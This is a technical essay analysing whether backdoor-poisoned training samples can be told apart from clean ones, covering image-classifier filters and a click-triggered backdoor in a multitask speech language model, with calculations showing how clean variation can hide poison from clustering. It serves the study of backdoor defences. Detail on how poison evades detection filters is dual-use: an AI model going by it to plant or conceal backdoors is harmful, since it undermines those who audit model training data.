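The filter seems to get steadily worse as poison increases, but these figures are weak evidence about overlap. At a poisoned fraction of one half, the filter's outlier score fails however far apart the groups are, and in the lower two rows it would tend to delete clean samples. More poison can also strengthen the backdoor itself, so the rise doesn't come from the filter alone. The figures are still good evidence that the filter doesn't protect a model with many small classes.

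### Does the type of trigger matter?

Qi and colleagues describe two reasons why a network might separate poisoned samples from clean ones. The first, which Tran and colleagues proposed, is that the network amplifies the trigger signal. The second is that the network learns a shortcut from the trigger to the target label and ignores the rest of the image. It then has in effect learned two unrelated tasks, and nothing in training makes it represent their samples similarly.

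Both reasons apply best to a fixed patch that works on any image, and BadNet poison was indeed the easiest to find. They apply less well to a source-specific trigger, where the network has to recognise both the patch and the image's class because the patch alone doesn't determine the label. Earlier work had reported that such triggers reduce the separation between poisoned and clean samples, but Qi and colleagues still saw a clear gap when they trained with ordinary data augmentation. SCAn and SPECTRE removed all of the TaCT poison, while spectral signatures and activation clustering missed much of it.

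The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) warns that triggers varying between images can also avoid leaving strong clusters or spectral signatures. The two older filters' low scores on ISSBA are consistent with this, but ISSBA's silhouette score of 0.39 is well above that of Blend, which uses the same picture every time. Guo and colleagues, citing an earlier study, write that SCAn fails against sample-specific triggers, but in Qi and colleagues' tests it removed 91.8% of the ISSBA poison. The disagreement may come from the triggers used or from how each group trained its models.

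Of the six standard attacks, Blend came closest to making poisoned and clean samples overlap. It spreads its trigger thinly over the whole image and had the lowest silhouette score. SPECTRE removed almost all the poisoned samples from the other five attacks, but not from Blend.

The poison that Qi and colleagues designed to evade clustering defeated activation clustering and the three other filters they tested on CIFAR-10. A boundary they fitted to labelled samples still showed a difference between poisoned and clean ones, but the difference is probably exaggerated because they plotted the same samples they had used to fit the boundary.

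### Clean labels and a frozen embedding

The strongest result against spectral signatures comes from *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020), which used a different kind of training. The researchers took an image network already trained on clean data, kept its embedding fixed, and trained only the final layer to distinguish two classes of image. The poisoned images had correct labels and looked ordinary, with no visible trigger. Averaged over ten pairs of classes, the model correctly classified 98.2% of clean images but only 43.7% of source-class images carrying the trigger.

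The target class in each pair contained 800 clean and 100 poisoned images. Saha and colleagues specified which class the filter should examine and allowed it to delete 135 images. It found none of the poisoned images in eight of the ten pairs, and 55 and 8 in the other two.

Deleting 135 of the 900 images at random would have removed about 15 poisoned ones and almost never missed them all, so the filter did worse than chance in eight pairs. In those pairs, the poisoned images must have been nearer the class average than many clean ones along the direction of greatest variance. That direction evidently followed some natural variation among the clean images, so the filter deleted the most extreme clean ones. The two groups may still have been separate in other directions. Saha and colleagues report little separation in a two-dimensional plot, but only for one pair.

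Correct labels alone do not explain the failure, because CL poison also has correct labels, and in Qi and colleagues' tests spectral signatures removed 94.4% of it and SPECTRE removed all of it. An important difference is that their network learned its embedding from the poisoned data, so training could amplify the trigger there. In Saha and colleagues' experiment, only the final layer was trained on the poisoned data, so the embedding could not change in response. The two attacks also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of freezing the embedding.

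*Checkerboard* (2026) reports a similar failure with a newer clean-label attack. On CIFAR-10, spectral signatures detected none of the poisoned images and flagged 15% of the clean ones. The paper attributes this to a trigger too faint to make the poisoned samples form a distinct group.

### Do the results carry over to other data?

The filters ranked differently when Qi and colleagues switched from CIFAR-10 to GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs with classes of unequal size. On GTSRB, SPECTRE removed none of the poison from the Blend, Dynamic or TaCT attacks. Spectral signatures removed between 70.9% and 97.5% of it, but also removed 17.8% of the clean images.

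This failure may well come from SPECTRE's choice of class. In these tests, SPECTRE deleted samples only from the class it rated most suspicious, so it would miss all of the poison if it chose the wrong one. Spectral signatures avoids that risk by deleting samples from every class, and its results suggest that the poison was still detectable.

The pattern was different again on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. SPECTRE removed all of the poison from a Blend attack and from an attack with a conspicuous patch, while activation clustering and SCAn removed none from either. The patch attack had a poisoning rate of 1%, or roughly 9% of the target class, so a very small poisoned fraction can't fully explain their failure. Activation clustering deleted 2.4% of the clean photographs, so it flagged the wrong clusters.

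The settings of the spectral signature defence also affect its results. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that the configuration researchers had usually chosen for code models was not the best in more than two thirds of attack scenarios. It also found that attack success after the defence correlated more closely with the share of retained samples that were clean than with the elimination rate.

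Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that this probably understates what several of them can do. When they repeated one CIFAR-100 attack ten times, attack success after defence varied widely for more than half of the methods. They also reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Over 73% of the papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and most of the attacks were dirty-label attacks with visible triggers. Poison is easiest to separate under these conditions, so the published record probably makes the separability assumption look safer than it is.

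## What happened when activation clustering was tried on a multitask speech model?

In the tests described so far, each network learned a single task. Fortier and colleagues applied k-means to the embeddings of a speech model that had learned several tasks, and the poisoned samples did not form a separate cluster. They concluded that in shared multitask embeddings "poisoned samples are not directly separable from benign ones".

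The study first appeared in October 2025 as *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models* (Fortier et al., 2025). Its conclusions then covered the attack, the role of each component and fine-tuning as a defence. Clustering became a main result only in later versions, which have a new title. The reported success rate of the emotion attack also fell from 99.3% to 93.7% in the revision, while accuracy on clean recordings stayed at 64.2%, so the researchers probably rescored the same model. The figures below come from the newest version.

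### The model and the attack

The system is a modified version of SpeechLLM, a model that answers written questions about a recording. Its audio encoder, WavLM Large, turns the recording into a sequence of vectors. A small convolutional network, called the connector, converts these vectors to the language model's input size. The language model, TinyLlama, takes them together with a prompt such as "What is the emotion of the speaker in the audio?" and generates the answer.

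WavLM and TinyLlama were both pretrained. Fortier and colleagues trained the connector, the last 15 of WavLM's 24 layers, and small adapters attached to TinyLlama, whose weights stayed fixed. The encoder could therefore adapt to the poisoned data, unlike the frozen embedding in Saha and colleagues' experiment.

They attacked four tasks in separate training runs.

| Attacked task | Recordings | Output the attacker wants | Poisoning rate | Attack success |
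|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | "This is a malicious sentence." | 5% | 99.2% |
| Emotion | CREMA-D (actors) | angry | 7.5% | 93.7% |
| Speaker's sex | VoxCeleb2 (celebrities) | female | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Speaker's age | VoxCeleb2 (celebrities) | 25 | 7.5% | 94.2% |

Each model also learned at least one task that the attacker did not attack. The LibriSpeech model predicted the speaker's sex as well as the words, the VoxCeleb2 models predicted sex and age, and the CREMA-D model performed all four tasks.

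The trigger was the click of a typewriter key, 220 milliseconds long and as loud as the speech, inserted at a random point in the recording. The method comes from *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (Fortier, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier attack on models that identify speakers. In that attack, clicks made a model name the wrong speaker up to 95% of the time, with as many as 50 target speakers.

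A single click did not work for transcription. Fortier and colleagues explain that its effect does not extend to words spoken several seconds away, so they repeated the click every 0.75 to 1.5 seconds. The same repetition lowered attack success in the emotion task by about ten percentage points, perhaps because the model treated so many clicks as background noise.

The backdoors did little damage to ordinary performance. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken, was 2.1% on clean recordings, compared with 2.5% for a model without a backdoor. Emotion accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 61.2% for the model without a backdoor. The attack also worked with other encoders, though less reliably with wav2vec 2.0, where it succeeded on 74.1% of triggered recordings for emotion and 51.8% for age.

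### How Fortier and colleagues clustered the embeddings

Fortier and colleagues ran a test based on activation clustering. They took the encoder's output for each recording, reduced it to 20 principal components, and ran k-means on the recordings in the target class. They then checked which clusters contained the poisoned recordings.

K-means needs one vector per recording, but WavLM produces a sequence of them. The researchers do not say how they combined the vectors, and the choice could matter a good deal. If they averaged over the whole recording, a click in a long recording would barely change the average unless its effect spread along the sequence beyond the nearby vectors.

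The emotion and sex tasks have ordinary target classes, "angry" and "female". The model outputs free text for transcription and a number for age, so the researchers had to construct substitute target classes for those two tasks.

For transcription, the researchers mixed 10,000 clean recordings with 500 poisoned ones. This tests whether triggered speech can be told apart from ordinary speech. It doesn't quite test the separability assumption, because no clean recording shares the poisoned ones' label (the attacker's sentence). A defender also wouldn't need embeddings to find this poison. About one training recording in twenty would have the same transcript, whatever the speaker had said, so a search for repeated transcripts would find it.

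For age, they used everyone labelled 18 to 32, seven years on either side of the target. This group combines 15 labels, and the model isn't trained to treat people of 18 and 32 as alike. The clean samples in the group may therefore be more spread out than those in a real class would be.

The procedure also differs in several ways from the one that Chen and colleagues tested.

| | Chen and colleagues | Fortier and colleagues |
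|---|---|---|
| Tasks per model | one | two to four |
| Source of the embedding | last hidden layer, just before the label | audio encoder, before the connector and language model |
| Reduction | usually 10 independent components | 20 principal components |
| Number of clusters | 2 | 2, then 4 |
| Poisoned share of the group | 10–33% | about 5% for transcription, 7% for sex and 27% for emotion |

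The 5% comes from 500 poisoned recordings among 10,500. The shares for sex and emotion are estimates from the formula for equal classes. *Deep Learning Techniques for Speech Emotion Recognition, from Databases to Models* reports that CREMA-D was designed to have similar numbers of recordings per emotion, so the estimate for "angry" should be close.

This makes emotion the most informative of the four tests. At 27%, the poisoned fraction is well within the range where activation clustering worked almost perfectly on images, so too little poison can't by itself explain a failure. For transcription and sex, the small poisoned fraction could be part of the problem.

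### Two clusters, then four

With two clusters, k-means mostly grouped the recordings by the speaker's sex and did not isolate the poison for any of the four tasks. A defender who followed the 2018 procedure would have had to choose between a cluster of mainly male voices and one of mainly female voices, with no reason to suspect either.

However, the speaker's sex can't explain the failure in all four tests. When the attacker targets the label "female", every poisoned recording in that class has a male speaker and every correctly labelled clean one has a female speaker, so splitting the class by the speaker's real sex would have perfectly separated the two. K-means did not isolate the poison there, so it must have divided the class in some other way. One possible reason is that training had moved triggered male voices towards female ones in the embedding, which would help the model give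 the attacker's answer.

Fortier and colleagues then settled on four clusters by trial and error. With four, the poisoned samples fell into a single cluster for every task. Random assignment to four clusters of equal size would have put about a quarter of them in each. The reduced embeddings therefore still contained information that separated most poisoned recordings from many of the clean ones.

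The click may not be what separates the poisoned samples from the clean ones. The poisoned samples have false labels, so in the emotion test a cluster might group recordings that don't sound angry, whether or not they contain the trigger. A filter could use either difference, but the result doesn't show that the encoder represents the trigger as a separate feature.

The emotion clusters also reflected what the actors said. In one of the four, 84% of the recordings contained the same sentence. CREMA-D has only twelve sentences, so each would make up about 8% of the clips if they were equally common, but they aren't. *Utterance Level Feature Aggregation with Deep Metric Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition* reports 7,442 clips by 91 actors, or about 82 per actor. Recording twelve sentences in six emotions takes 72 clips. Even if the other ten all repeated one sentence, that sentence would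 make up 16 of the 82, or about 20%. The cluster's 84% is at least four times that, so k-means had grouped these recordings largely by sentence.

Fortier and colleagues take these groupings as a sign that the embedding is organised primarily by the tasks the model learned and secondarily by the backdoor. The CREMA-D model's tasks did include both sex and spoken words.

The four-cluster result would be hard for a defender to use. The researchers knew which recordings were poisoned, so they could see when a given number of clusters grouped them together. A defender would have to choose the number of clusters without that knowledge, then decide which cluster to delete. Even a cluster that groups the poisoned recordings together can also contain clean ones.

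### Is a cluster with 35% poison unusual?

In one such cluster from the age test, 35% of the recordings were poisoned, so deleting the cluster would remove nearly two clean recordings for every poisoned one.

Whether 35% is high depends on how much of the whole group labelled 18 to 32 was poisoned. Fortier and colleagues do not report that share, but it can be estimated from the poisoning rate. Every poisoned recording is labelled 25, so all end up in the group, even those of much older speakers. Let *q* be the share of recordings whose true labels lie between 18 and 32. After poisoning at rate *r*, the group contains the original *q* plus *r*(1 − *q*) from outside the range. The poisoned share of all recordings is slightly less than *r*, because the attacker skips speakers who are already 25.

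The table uses *r* = 7.5%. It assumes that each age in the range is equally common and that the clustered group has the same proportions as the training set.

| True share aged 18–32 | Poison in the whole group | 35% compared with the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 0.8 times |
| 15% | 35% | the same |
| 20% | 28% | 1.2 times |
| 30% | 21% | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 13% | 2.6 times |

If few of the speakers are young, a cluster with 35% poison is no more poisoned than the group it came from, so k-means has not concentrated the poison. If half are young, the cluster has 2.6 times the group's share of poison. Hechmi, Trong and colleagues (2021) compiled the age labels from celebrity databases, as described in *VoxCeleb Enrichment for Age and Gender Recognition*. Perhaps 20–30% of the celebrities are aged 18 to 32, which would make the concentration modest, but this share is a guess.

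If one cluster contains all of the poison, its concentration must be higher than the whole group's, because the other clusters contain none. If the cluster with 35% poison contained all of it, that cluster was enriched, and only the amount is uncertain. For instance, if 21% of the group was poisoned, the cluster would have to contain about 60% of the group's recordings, which would make it a very coarse filter.

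Even exclusionary reclassification, the most reliable of the 2018 decision rules, would probably have classified a cluster like this one as clean. In a classification task, if 65% of the samples were clean and the model were accurate, at least 65% of the left-out samples would keep their label and at most 35% would receive the most common other label. The ratio would be at least about 1.9, above the threshold of 1.

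### The trigger still moves every recording

The trigger leaves more than a slight trace in the encoder's output, although the clustering results might suggest otherwise. Fortier and colleagues showed this with a second measurement, in which they compared the embedding of a clean recording with the embedding of the same recording with the trigger. They used cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

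The similarity was 0.62 (an angle of about 52 degrees) for transcription and between 0.77 and 0.87 (about 30 to 40 degrees) for the other three tasks. If the two vectors in a pair have the same length, the trigger moves the embedding by about 87% of that length for transcription and by about 51–68% for the others.

Transcription had the largest shift, but it was also the only task with repeated clicks, around nine in ten seconds of speech compared with one for the other attacks. The difference may therefore come from the amount of added sound and not from how the model learned the backdoor. A click as loud as the speaker's voice is a real change in the audio, so part of the shift would presumably also occur in an encoder that had never seen poisoned data. Running the same pairs through a clean encoder would show how much the backdoor adds.

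The values are also hard to interpret without knowing how similar two ordinary recordings are. If two angry recordings by different women typically have a similarity of 0.95, a trigger that lowers the similarity to 0.87 moves a recording farther than a change of speaker does, and poisoned samples should be fairly easy to notice. If the typical similarity is 0.5, the same trigger moves the recording less than a change of speaker does.

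Clustering can fail even when the shift within pairs is large, as in the invented Set B. Comparing a recording with its own clean copy cancels out the speaker, the sentence and the emotion, leaving only the trigger's effect. K-means has no clean copy to compare with, so the shift is mixed with every other difference between recordings.

The size of the shift also doesn't predict how durable a backdoor is. The transcription backdoor moved embeddings the most, but it disappeared completely when the researchers kept the poisoned encoder and retrained the later parts of the model on clean data. The emotion backdoor partly survived the same retraining.

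### Is multitask training the cause?

Fortier and colleagues attribute the failure to multitask training. To support this, they would need to compare their model with one that uses the same encoder, recordings and trigger but learns only the attacked task. Their main text doesn't include that comparison. Their speech results appear alongside other researchers' results on images and film reviews, which came from models that differed from theirs in nearly every respect.

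The grouping by sex shows why the missing comparison matters. Sex was one of the learned tasks in all three datasets, so the grouping fits the paper's explanation, but it could also have a simpler cause. Male and female voices usually differ in pitch and timbre, and a pretrained speech encoder probably represents that difference even without training to identify the speaker's sex. A model trained only on emotion could then split the same way. The sentence cluster is similarly ambiguous, because a pretrained speech encoder also represents words.

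Task difficulty is another possible cause. It is most plausible that clean samples of one class look alike when the network has learned the class well. The speech model classified only 64.2% of clean emotion recordings correctly, so clean "angry" recordings may not have formed a compact group. People also find these recordings difficult, and listeners who heard only the audio recognised the intended emotion 40.9% of the time. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the clean model correctly identified the speaker's sex in about 98% of VoxCeleb2 recordings, and k-means did not isolate the poison there either.

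The choice of layer may matter more. In an image classifier, the last hidden layer feeds directly into the decision about the label. The speech encoder's output still has to pass through the connector and all of TinyLlama, and it has not yet been combined with the question. A vector from later in the language model, taken just before it answers a question about emotion, would be closer to the layer that Chen and colleagues used. Poisoned and clean recordings might form separate groups there even if they overlap in the encoder. The test still applies to a defender who receives or inspects only the encoder, which is also where the tasks share an embedding.

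Principal component analysis could also have hidden some of the poison, as it would in Set B. If the trigger acts mainly along a direction of small variance, its effect could fall outside the first 20 of 1,024 principal components. Chen and colleagues found independent component analysis more effective in their tests.

Finally, the researchers tried only one kind of filter. In Qi and colleagues' image tests, SPECTRE found poison that activation clustering had missed entirely. Without a comparable test on the speech embeddings, the failure of k-means is weak evidence about whether filters that look for outliers or rescale the embedding first would work.

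### What "not directly separable" means

The phrase is accurate if "directly" means using k-means with two clusters to find the poison in the encoder's output. The evidence is consistent across four tasks and three datasets, though all of it comes from one system, one type of trigger and dirty-label poison. It shows that a defender can't trust the result of applying the standard two-cluster procedure to such an encoder.

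Fortier and colleagues did not directly test whether a classifier trained on recordings labeled as poisoned or clean could tell the two apart in recordings it had not seen. Their attack results nevertheless provide indirect evidence that the embeddings of poisoned and clean recordings differ.

TinyLlama receives the audio only through the encoder and the connector. In the transcription attack, it output the attacker's exact sentence for 99.2% of triggered recordings. Its word error rate on clean recordings was 2.1%, so it can only rarely have output the attacker's sentence for them, since that would usually get almost every word wrong. The connector and TinyLlama therefore separated triggered recordings from clean ones almost perfectly, using only the encoder's output. They had in effect been trained with labels, because the attacker's transcript marked every poisoned recording in the training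 data.

This argument applies to a large non-linear network that processes the full sequence of vectors. It does not guarantee that a flat boundary could separate triggered recordings from clean ones once each recording is reduced to a single vector. It is also weaker for the other tasks. A model that answers "angry" may be responding to the click or to an angry voice, so the answer alone doesn't show which recordings were triggered.

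## Why would a multitask embedding hide poison that a single-task one exposes?

In most of the speech tests, k-means split the target class by the speaker's sex and missed the poison. But variation among clean samples doesn't always defeat a filter. In 2018, Chen and colleagues and Tran and colleagues each tested this by merging different kinds of images under one label, and both filters still found the poison. Their networks had only one task, which didn't require them to tell the merged images apart. A second task can require the network to separate such groups, and the variation between them may then be larger than the variation caused by the poison.

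### Merged classes in the 2018 tests

Chen and colleagues worried that k-means might split a varied class into its natural subgroups, so they gave the handwritten digits 7, 8 and 9 a single label, "7+", and poisoned that class. The filter's F1 score was 99.78% when the poison was altered sixes, and 99.68% when it was altered fours, fives and sixes. The filter also made no errors on a class of warning signs that included pedestrian crossings, merging lanes, road dips and traffic lights.

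Without poison, k-means split the 7+ class into clusters of 30% and 70%, which is close to what separating one digit from the other two would give. Clean fours split in the same proportions, so the cluster sizes don't show that k-means separated the 7+ class by digit.

Tran and colleagues tested how much clean variation their spectral filter could tolerate by combining the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10 into a class called "pets" and adding cars with a trigger to it. They tried four triggers, each with two amounts of poison. The filter removed every poisoned image in all eight runs, and after retraining the attack succeeded on at most 0.3% of triggered images. When they reversed the attack and labelled triggered pets as cars, the filter left between zero and six poisoned images.

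### Why the merged groups stayed close together

When Chen and colleagues plotted the 7+ class, the sevens, eights and nines were much less distinct from one another than from the poison. They suspected this was because all three had the same label, so the network never had to learn the differences between them.

Later research suggests that training can reduce such differences. Papyan, Han and Donoho described an effect called neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). If training continues after the network classifies every training sample correctly, the last-layer embeddings within each class become nearly identical. The class averages also move towards being equally far apart.

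Complete collapse would put all the clean sevens, eights and nines at one point, which would help a filter by leaving no natural variation for k-means to split on. But the poisoned samples have the same label, so they would end up at that point too, and the filter couldn't separate them from the clean ones.

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) shows that triggered samples were indistinguishable from clean samples of their original class in the raw images. But in the last layer before the network's decision, they had moved towards the average of the target class.

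*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (Gu, Javidi and colleagues, 2024) found that poison can also weaken the collapse. It measured variation within classes relative to variation between them. On the GTSRB traffic signs, this measure was 0.16 without poison, and 1.35, 2.25 and 5.06 at poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. A separate group of poisoned samples in the target class could cause such a rise, but the measure averages over all classes, so it doesn't show where the variation is. GTSRB is also an extreme case because it has 43 classes. If they were equally common, a 5% poisoning rate would make about two thirds of the target class poison. On CIFAR-10 there was no significant difference, and on CIFAR-100 the values at rates of 0%, 1% and 5% were almost the same (0.89, 0.92 and 0.88).

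In practice, networks rarely collapse completely. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a network on the five labels until it showed neural collapse. Each merged class still consisted of two small groups that matched the original classes, and these groups remained distinct even after 1,000 passes through the data.

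Yang and colleagues then tried to recover the ten original labels from the embeddings. They reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps nearby points close together, and split each merged class with k-means. A linear classifier trained on the recovered labels scored over 93% on the original ten-class test, about as well as a network trained on the real labels.

These results qualify Chen and colleagues' explanation, because a network can represent a difference that its task never required. They also help explain why poison remains detectable. When aeroplanes are labelled "bird", the bird class contains two kinds of image, much like the merged classes, except that one kind carries a trigger. If collapse leaves the two kinds slightly apart, a filter may still separate them.

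The leftover differences were smaller between similar classes. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on the 20 official groups of related CIFAR-100 classes, bicycles overlapped with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, while buses and trains remained separate from bicycles. Classes merged at random separated much better. Cats and dogs are fairly similar, so "pets" was probably an easy test for the spectral filter, and a class that combined cats with ships would have been harder.

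The effect also depends on the network's design. Yang and colleagues found the small groups in two families of image networks but not in a third, VGG. Yet Tran and colleagues report similar filtering results for VGG, so the trigger may leave a trace even where other differences within a class disappear. The two studies trained their networks differently, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### What a second task requires

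*Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (Abascal, Berrios et al., 2025) describes the usual way to train a shared embedding. Each task has its own linear classifier, called a head, that reads the encoder's output. Training adjusts the encoder and heads together to minimize the total error over all tasks. Because the heads are linear, the encoder has to arrange the inputs so that a flat boundary can divide them correctly for each task.

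This limits how far a class can collapse. A linear head computes a score *w* · *x* + *b* from the embedding *x*, where *w* and *b* are learned in training. If the head for the speaker's sex gives a man and a woman scores that differ by *m*, their embeddings must be at least *m*/‖*w*‖ apart. The embeddings can't be at the same point, even if both speakers are angry and the emotion head gives them the same score.

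*Provable Multi-Task Representation Learning by Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) derives a related result for a small network with yes-or-no tasks. With labels of +1 or −1, training pulls two inputs' embeddings together roughly in proportion to the average product of their labels across the tasks. This average is 1 for inputs whose labels match on every task and 0 for inputs whose labels match on half.

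The table applies this rule to a simplified speech model that decides whether a speaker is angry. In the last column, the model also decides whether the speaker is a woman.

| Pair of recordings, all labelled "angry" | Emotion only | Emotion and sex |
|---|---|---|
| Clean man, clean woman | 1 | 0 |
| Clean woman, poisoned woman | 1 | 1 |
| Clean man, poisoned man | 1 | 1 |
| Clean woman, poisoned man | 1 | 0 |

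With one task, training pulls all of the recordings together. Adding the second task removes the pull between men and women, but clean and poisoned recordings of the same sex still attract each other fully. The labels thus preserve the division by sex and do nothing to preserve the division between clean and poisoned. (The trigger still leaves a trace, because the network needs it to fit the false labels.)

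Multitask training may also make some poison easier to detect. In the paper's experiments, networks pretrained on many tasks learned to ignore input directions that no task used, while networks pretrained on one task did not. A second task preserves only the distinctions required for it, so other variation among clean samples could shrink, making the poison stand out more.

*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) states that no one had previously characterised neural collapse in networks with several heads. It found that classes collapsed within each head, but that the class averages of different tasks had no consistent arrangement relative to one another. Its networks learned the tasks one after another, and each input belonged to only one task, whereas in the speech model the same recording has a label for every task.

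If such a model did collapse, recordings would probably gather at a separate point for each combination of labels. In CREMA-D, the collection with emotion labels, the "angry" class would then have 24 points, one for each pairing of two sexes and twelve sentences, before accounting for age. Two clusters could not both represent that structure and isolate the poison.

The speech model of Fortier and colleagues need not follow this pattern closely, because its later components can help separate the classes, so the encoder doesn't have to make every task solvable with a flat boundary. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) also notes that intermediate layers usually collapse less than the deepest ones, which is another reason this encoder might keep male and female speakers apart even without a task that requires it.

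### Comparing the variance from poison and from sex

A simple calculation shows how much a second attribute can matter. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and real embeddings are more complicated.

Suppose that every embedding in the target class starts from the same point. Men's embeddings are shifted by a vector *g*, and poisoned embeddings by a vector Δ. Random noise with variance σ² in every direction is then added to each. Let *p* be the share of men and ε the poisoned fraction, and assume that men make up the same share of the clean and poisoned samples. The covariance matrix, which gives the variance of the class in every direction, is

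Σ = σ²*I* + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ + *p*(1 − *p*)*gg*ᵀ.

The first term is the noise. The second adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along Δ, and the third adds *p*(1 − *p*)‖*g*‖² along *g*. The factors ε(1 − ε) and *p*(1 − *p*) are largest when a group makes up half of the class and small when it is rare. (The formula is a special case of one in Tran and colleagues' proof, which allows the two groups to have any covariance.)

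Now suppose that Δ and *g* are at right angles. The direction of greatest variance is then Δ only if the poison adds more variance than the attribute does:

‖Δ‖ / ‖*g*‖ > √( *p*(1 − *p*) / (ε(1 − ε)) ).

Almost the same condition applies to k-means with two clusters if the groups are well separated, because splitting off a group reduces the average squared distance by the variance that group adds. The table shows how many times larger the poison's gap must be than the attribute's gap when half of the class are men.

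| Poisoned fraction | Required ratio of poison gap to attribute gap |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0 |
| 3% | 2.9 |
| 7.5% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 1.7 |
| 27% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.0 |

By this calculation, for the spectral filter to find the 5% poison in the "pets" test, the triggered cars had to be at least about 2.3 times as far from the pets as cats were from dogs. Otherwise, the filter would have followed the difference between cats and dogs. It found all the poison, which fits the idea that a single-task network keeps cats and dogs close together.

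The emotion attack on the speech model, at the other end of the table, had an estimated poisoned fraction of 27%, so the poison's gap needed to be only 1.1 times the gap between men and women for k-means to separate it. K-means still missed the poison, so if the calculation applies, the gap between men and women in the encoder must have been at least 0.9 times as large as the poison's. Comparing the group averages could check this.

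Attributes with two equally common values hide poison best. If only 10% of the class had the attribute, the required ratio at a poisoned fraction of 7.5% would fall from 1.9 to 1.1. Attributes with many values also have less effect, because they spread their variance over many directions. If an attribute has *k* equally common values whose averages all lie a distance *d* apart, its variance in any one direction is *d*²/(2*k*), which is *d*²/4 for two values and *d*²/24 for twelve.

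If the two sexes were as far apart in the embedding as the twelve sentences are from one another, the speaker's sex would therefore add six times as much variance to the leading direction as the choice of sentence. This fits the order in which the groupings appeared in the speech model. With two clusters, the split mostly followed sex, and a cluster dominated by one sentence appeared when there were four clusters. The fit is only approximate, because the sentences were not equally common.

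### A worked example

Suppose the noise variance is 1, the attribute's gap is 6 and the poison's gap is √80, or about 8.94. The poisoned fraction is 7.5%, and half of the class are men. The poison's gap is exactly the size that Tran and colleagues' lemma requires at this fraction if clean samples vary only by noise.

The poison then adds 0.075 × 0.925 × 80 = 5.55 units of variance, and the attribute adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 36 = 9. The table compares this class with one that has no attribute.

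| | Without the attribute | With the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Variance along the poison's direction | 6.55 | 6.55 |
| Variance along the attribute's direction | 1 | 10 |
| Direction of greatest variance | poison | attribute |
| Reduction in average squared distance from isolating the poison | 5.55 | 5.55 |
| Reduction from the best competing split in two | 0.64 | 9 |
| Errors of a boundary fitted with labels | about 4 in a million | about 4 in a million |

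Both filters should find the poison easily without the attribute. When the attribute is present, k-means separates the men from the women and produces two clusters of equal size, each with 7.5% poison. A defender who compared cluster sizes would conclude that the class was clean.

The spectral filter fails in the same way. Its score now measures how far a recording lies from the class average along the attribute's direction, and poisoned recordings lie no farther out than clean ones. If the filter deleted 1.5 times as many recordings as were poisoned, or 11.25% of the class, it would remove about 11% of the poison, the same as deleting that many recordings at random.

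The poison hasn't changed. A defender who knew which samples were poisoned could separate the class almost perfectly by placing a flat boundary halfway between the clean and poisoned averages. Each average would be 4.47 standard deviations from the boundary, so if the noise follows a bell curve, about four samples in a million would fall on the wrong side.

Fortier and colleagues describe the backdoor feature as "diluted" by the other tasks. In this example, the trigger moves embeddings as far as before and adds the same variance, so the feature is weaker only relative to another direction that now varies more. The poison's direction has the second-largest variance, so keeping 20 principal components would preserve it. Detection fails when it uses only one direction or two clusters. Whitening, which rescales the embedding to even out clean variation, could therefore change the result.

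The poison would need a gap of about 11.4 to lead again. The lemma now requires a gap of about 28, because it treats the attribute's variance as if it were present in every direction.

### Why more clusters help, and when they don't

With three clusters, k-means can separate the men from the women and still isolate the poison. This division reduces the average squared distance by 13.9. The best alternative isolates the poison of only one sex and leaves the other sex's poison with the clean samples, which reduces the average by 11.8. K-means should therefore put nearly all the poison in its own cluster. That cluster would be easy to notice because it would contain about 7.5% of the class, while the other two would contain about 46% each.

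A fourth cluster doesn't improve the result, because the best remaining split separates the poisoned men from the poisoned women, leaving two poisoned clusters of about 3.75% each. In the speech model, however, the poison fell into one cluster when there were four. That encoder's clusters also reflected the spoken sentence, so one attribute is evidently not enough to describe it.

Suppose the class has a second attribute, such as whether the speaker is older or younger, that is independent of sex and also divides the class in half. If both attributes have gaps of 7, each adds 12.25 units of variance. With two, three or four clusters, k-means then reduces variance more by splitting along the attributes than by isolating the poison. It isolates the poison only with five clusters, one for each combination of sex and age and one for the poison.

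The number of clusters a defender needs depends on how many attributes separate the samples more strongly than the poison does, and the defender doesn't know how strongly the poison separates them. With too few clusters, poisoned samples stay mixed with clean ones. With too many, clean and poisoned groups both split, so a small cluster is no longer a clear sign of poison.

### When the calculation fails

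The calculation treats the trigger's shift and the attribute's shift as perpendicular. There is loose support for this in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, where Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found that, for most existing attacks, the weight changes that teach a network the backdoor tend to be nearly perpendicular to those that teach it the ordinary task. In one example with BadNets, the angle was about 72 degrees early in training and 79 degrees later. But these angles between weight changes don't determine the angle between two shifts in the embedding.

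If the shifts were parallel, the poison in the worked example could be easier to find. The clean groups would lie 3.7 and 2.3 units from the class average, and the poisoned groups 5.3 and 11.3 units. The spectral filter would then catch nearly all the poison in the farther group and some in the nearer one. Poison is harder for this filter to find when the shifts are perpendicular, because it doesn't stand out at all along the attribute's direction.

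The calculation also assumes that the poison's gap is fixed, but its size depends on training. Fortier and colleagues found that a click as loud as a speaker's voice caused little or no shift in the output of a model trained on clean data, so the poisoned encoder must have learned nearly all of its shift. An encoder trained on one task could learn a larger or smaller shift than one trained on four. If adding tasks increased the gap enough, the poison could remain the main source of variation.

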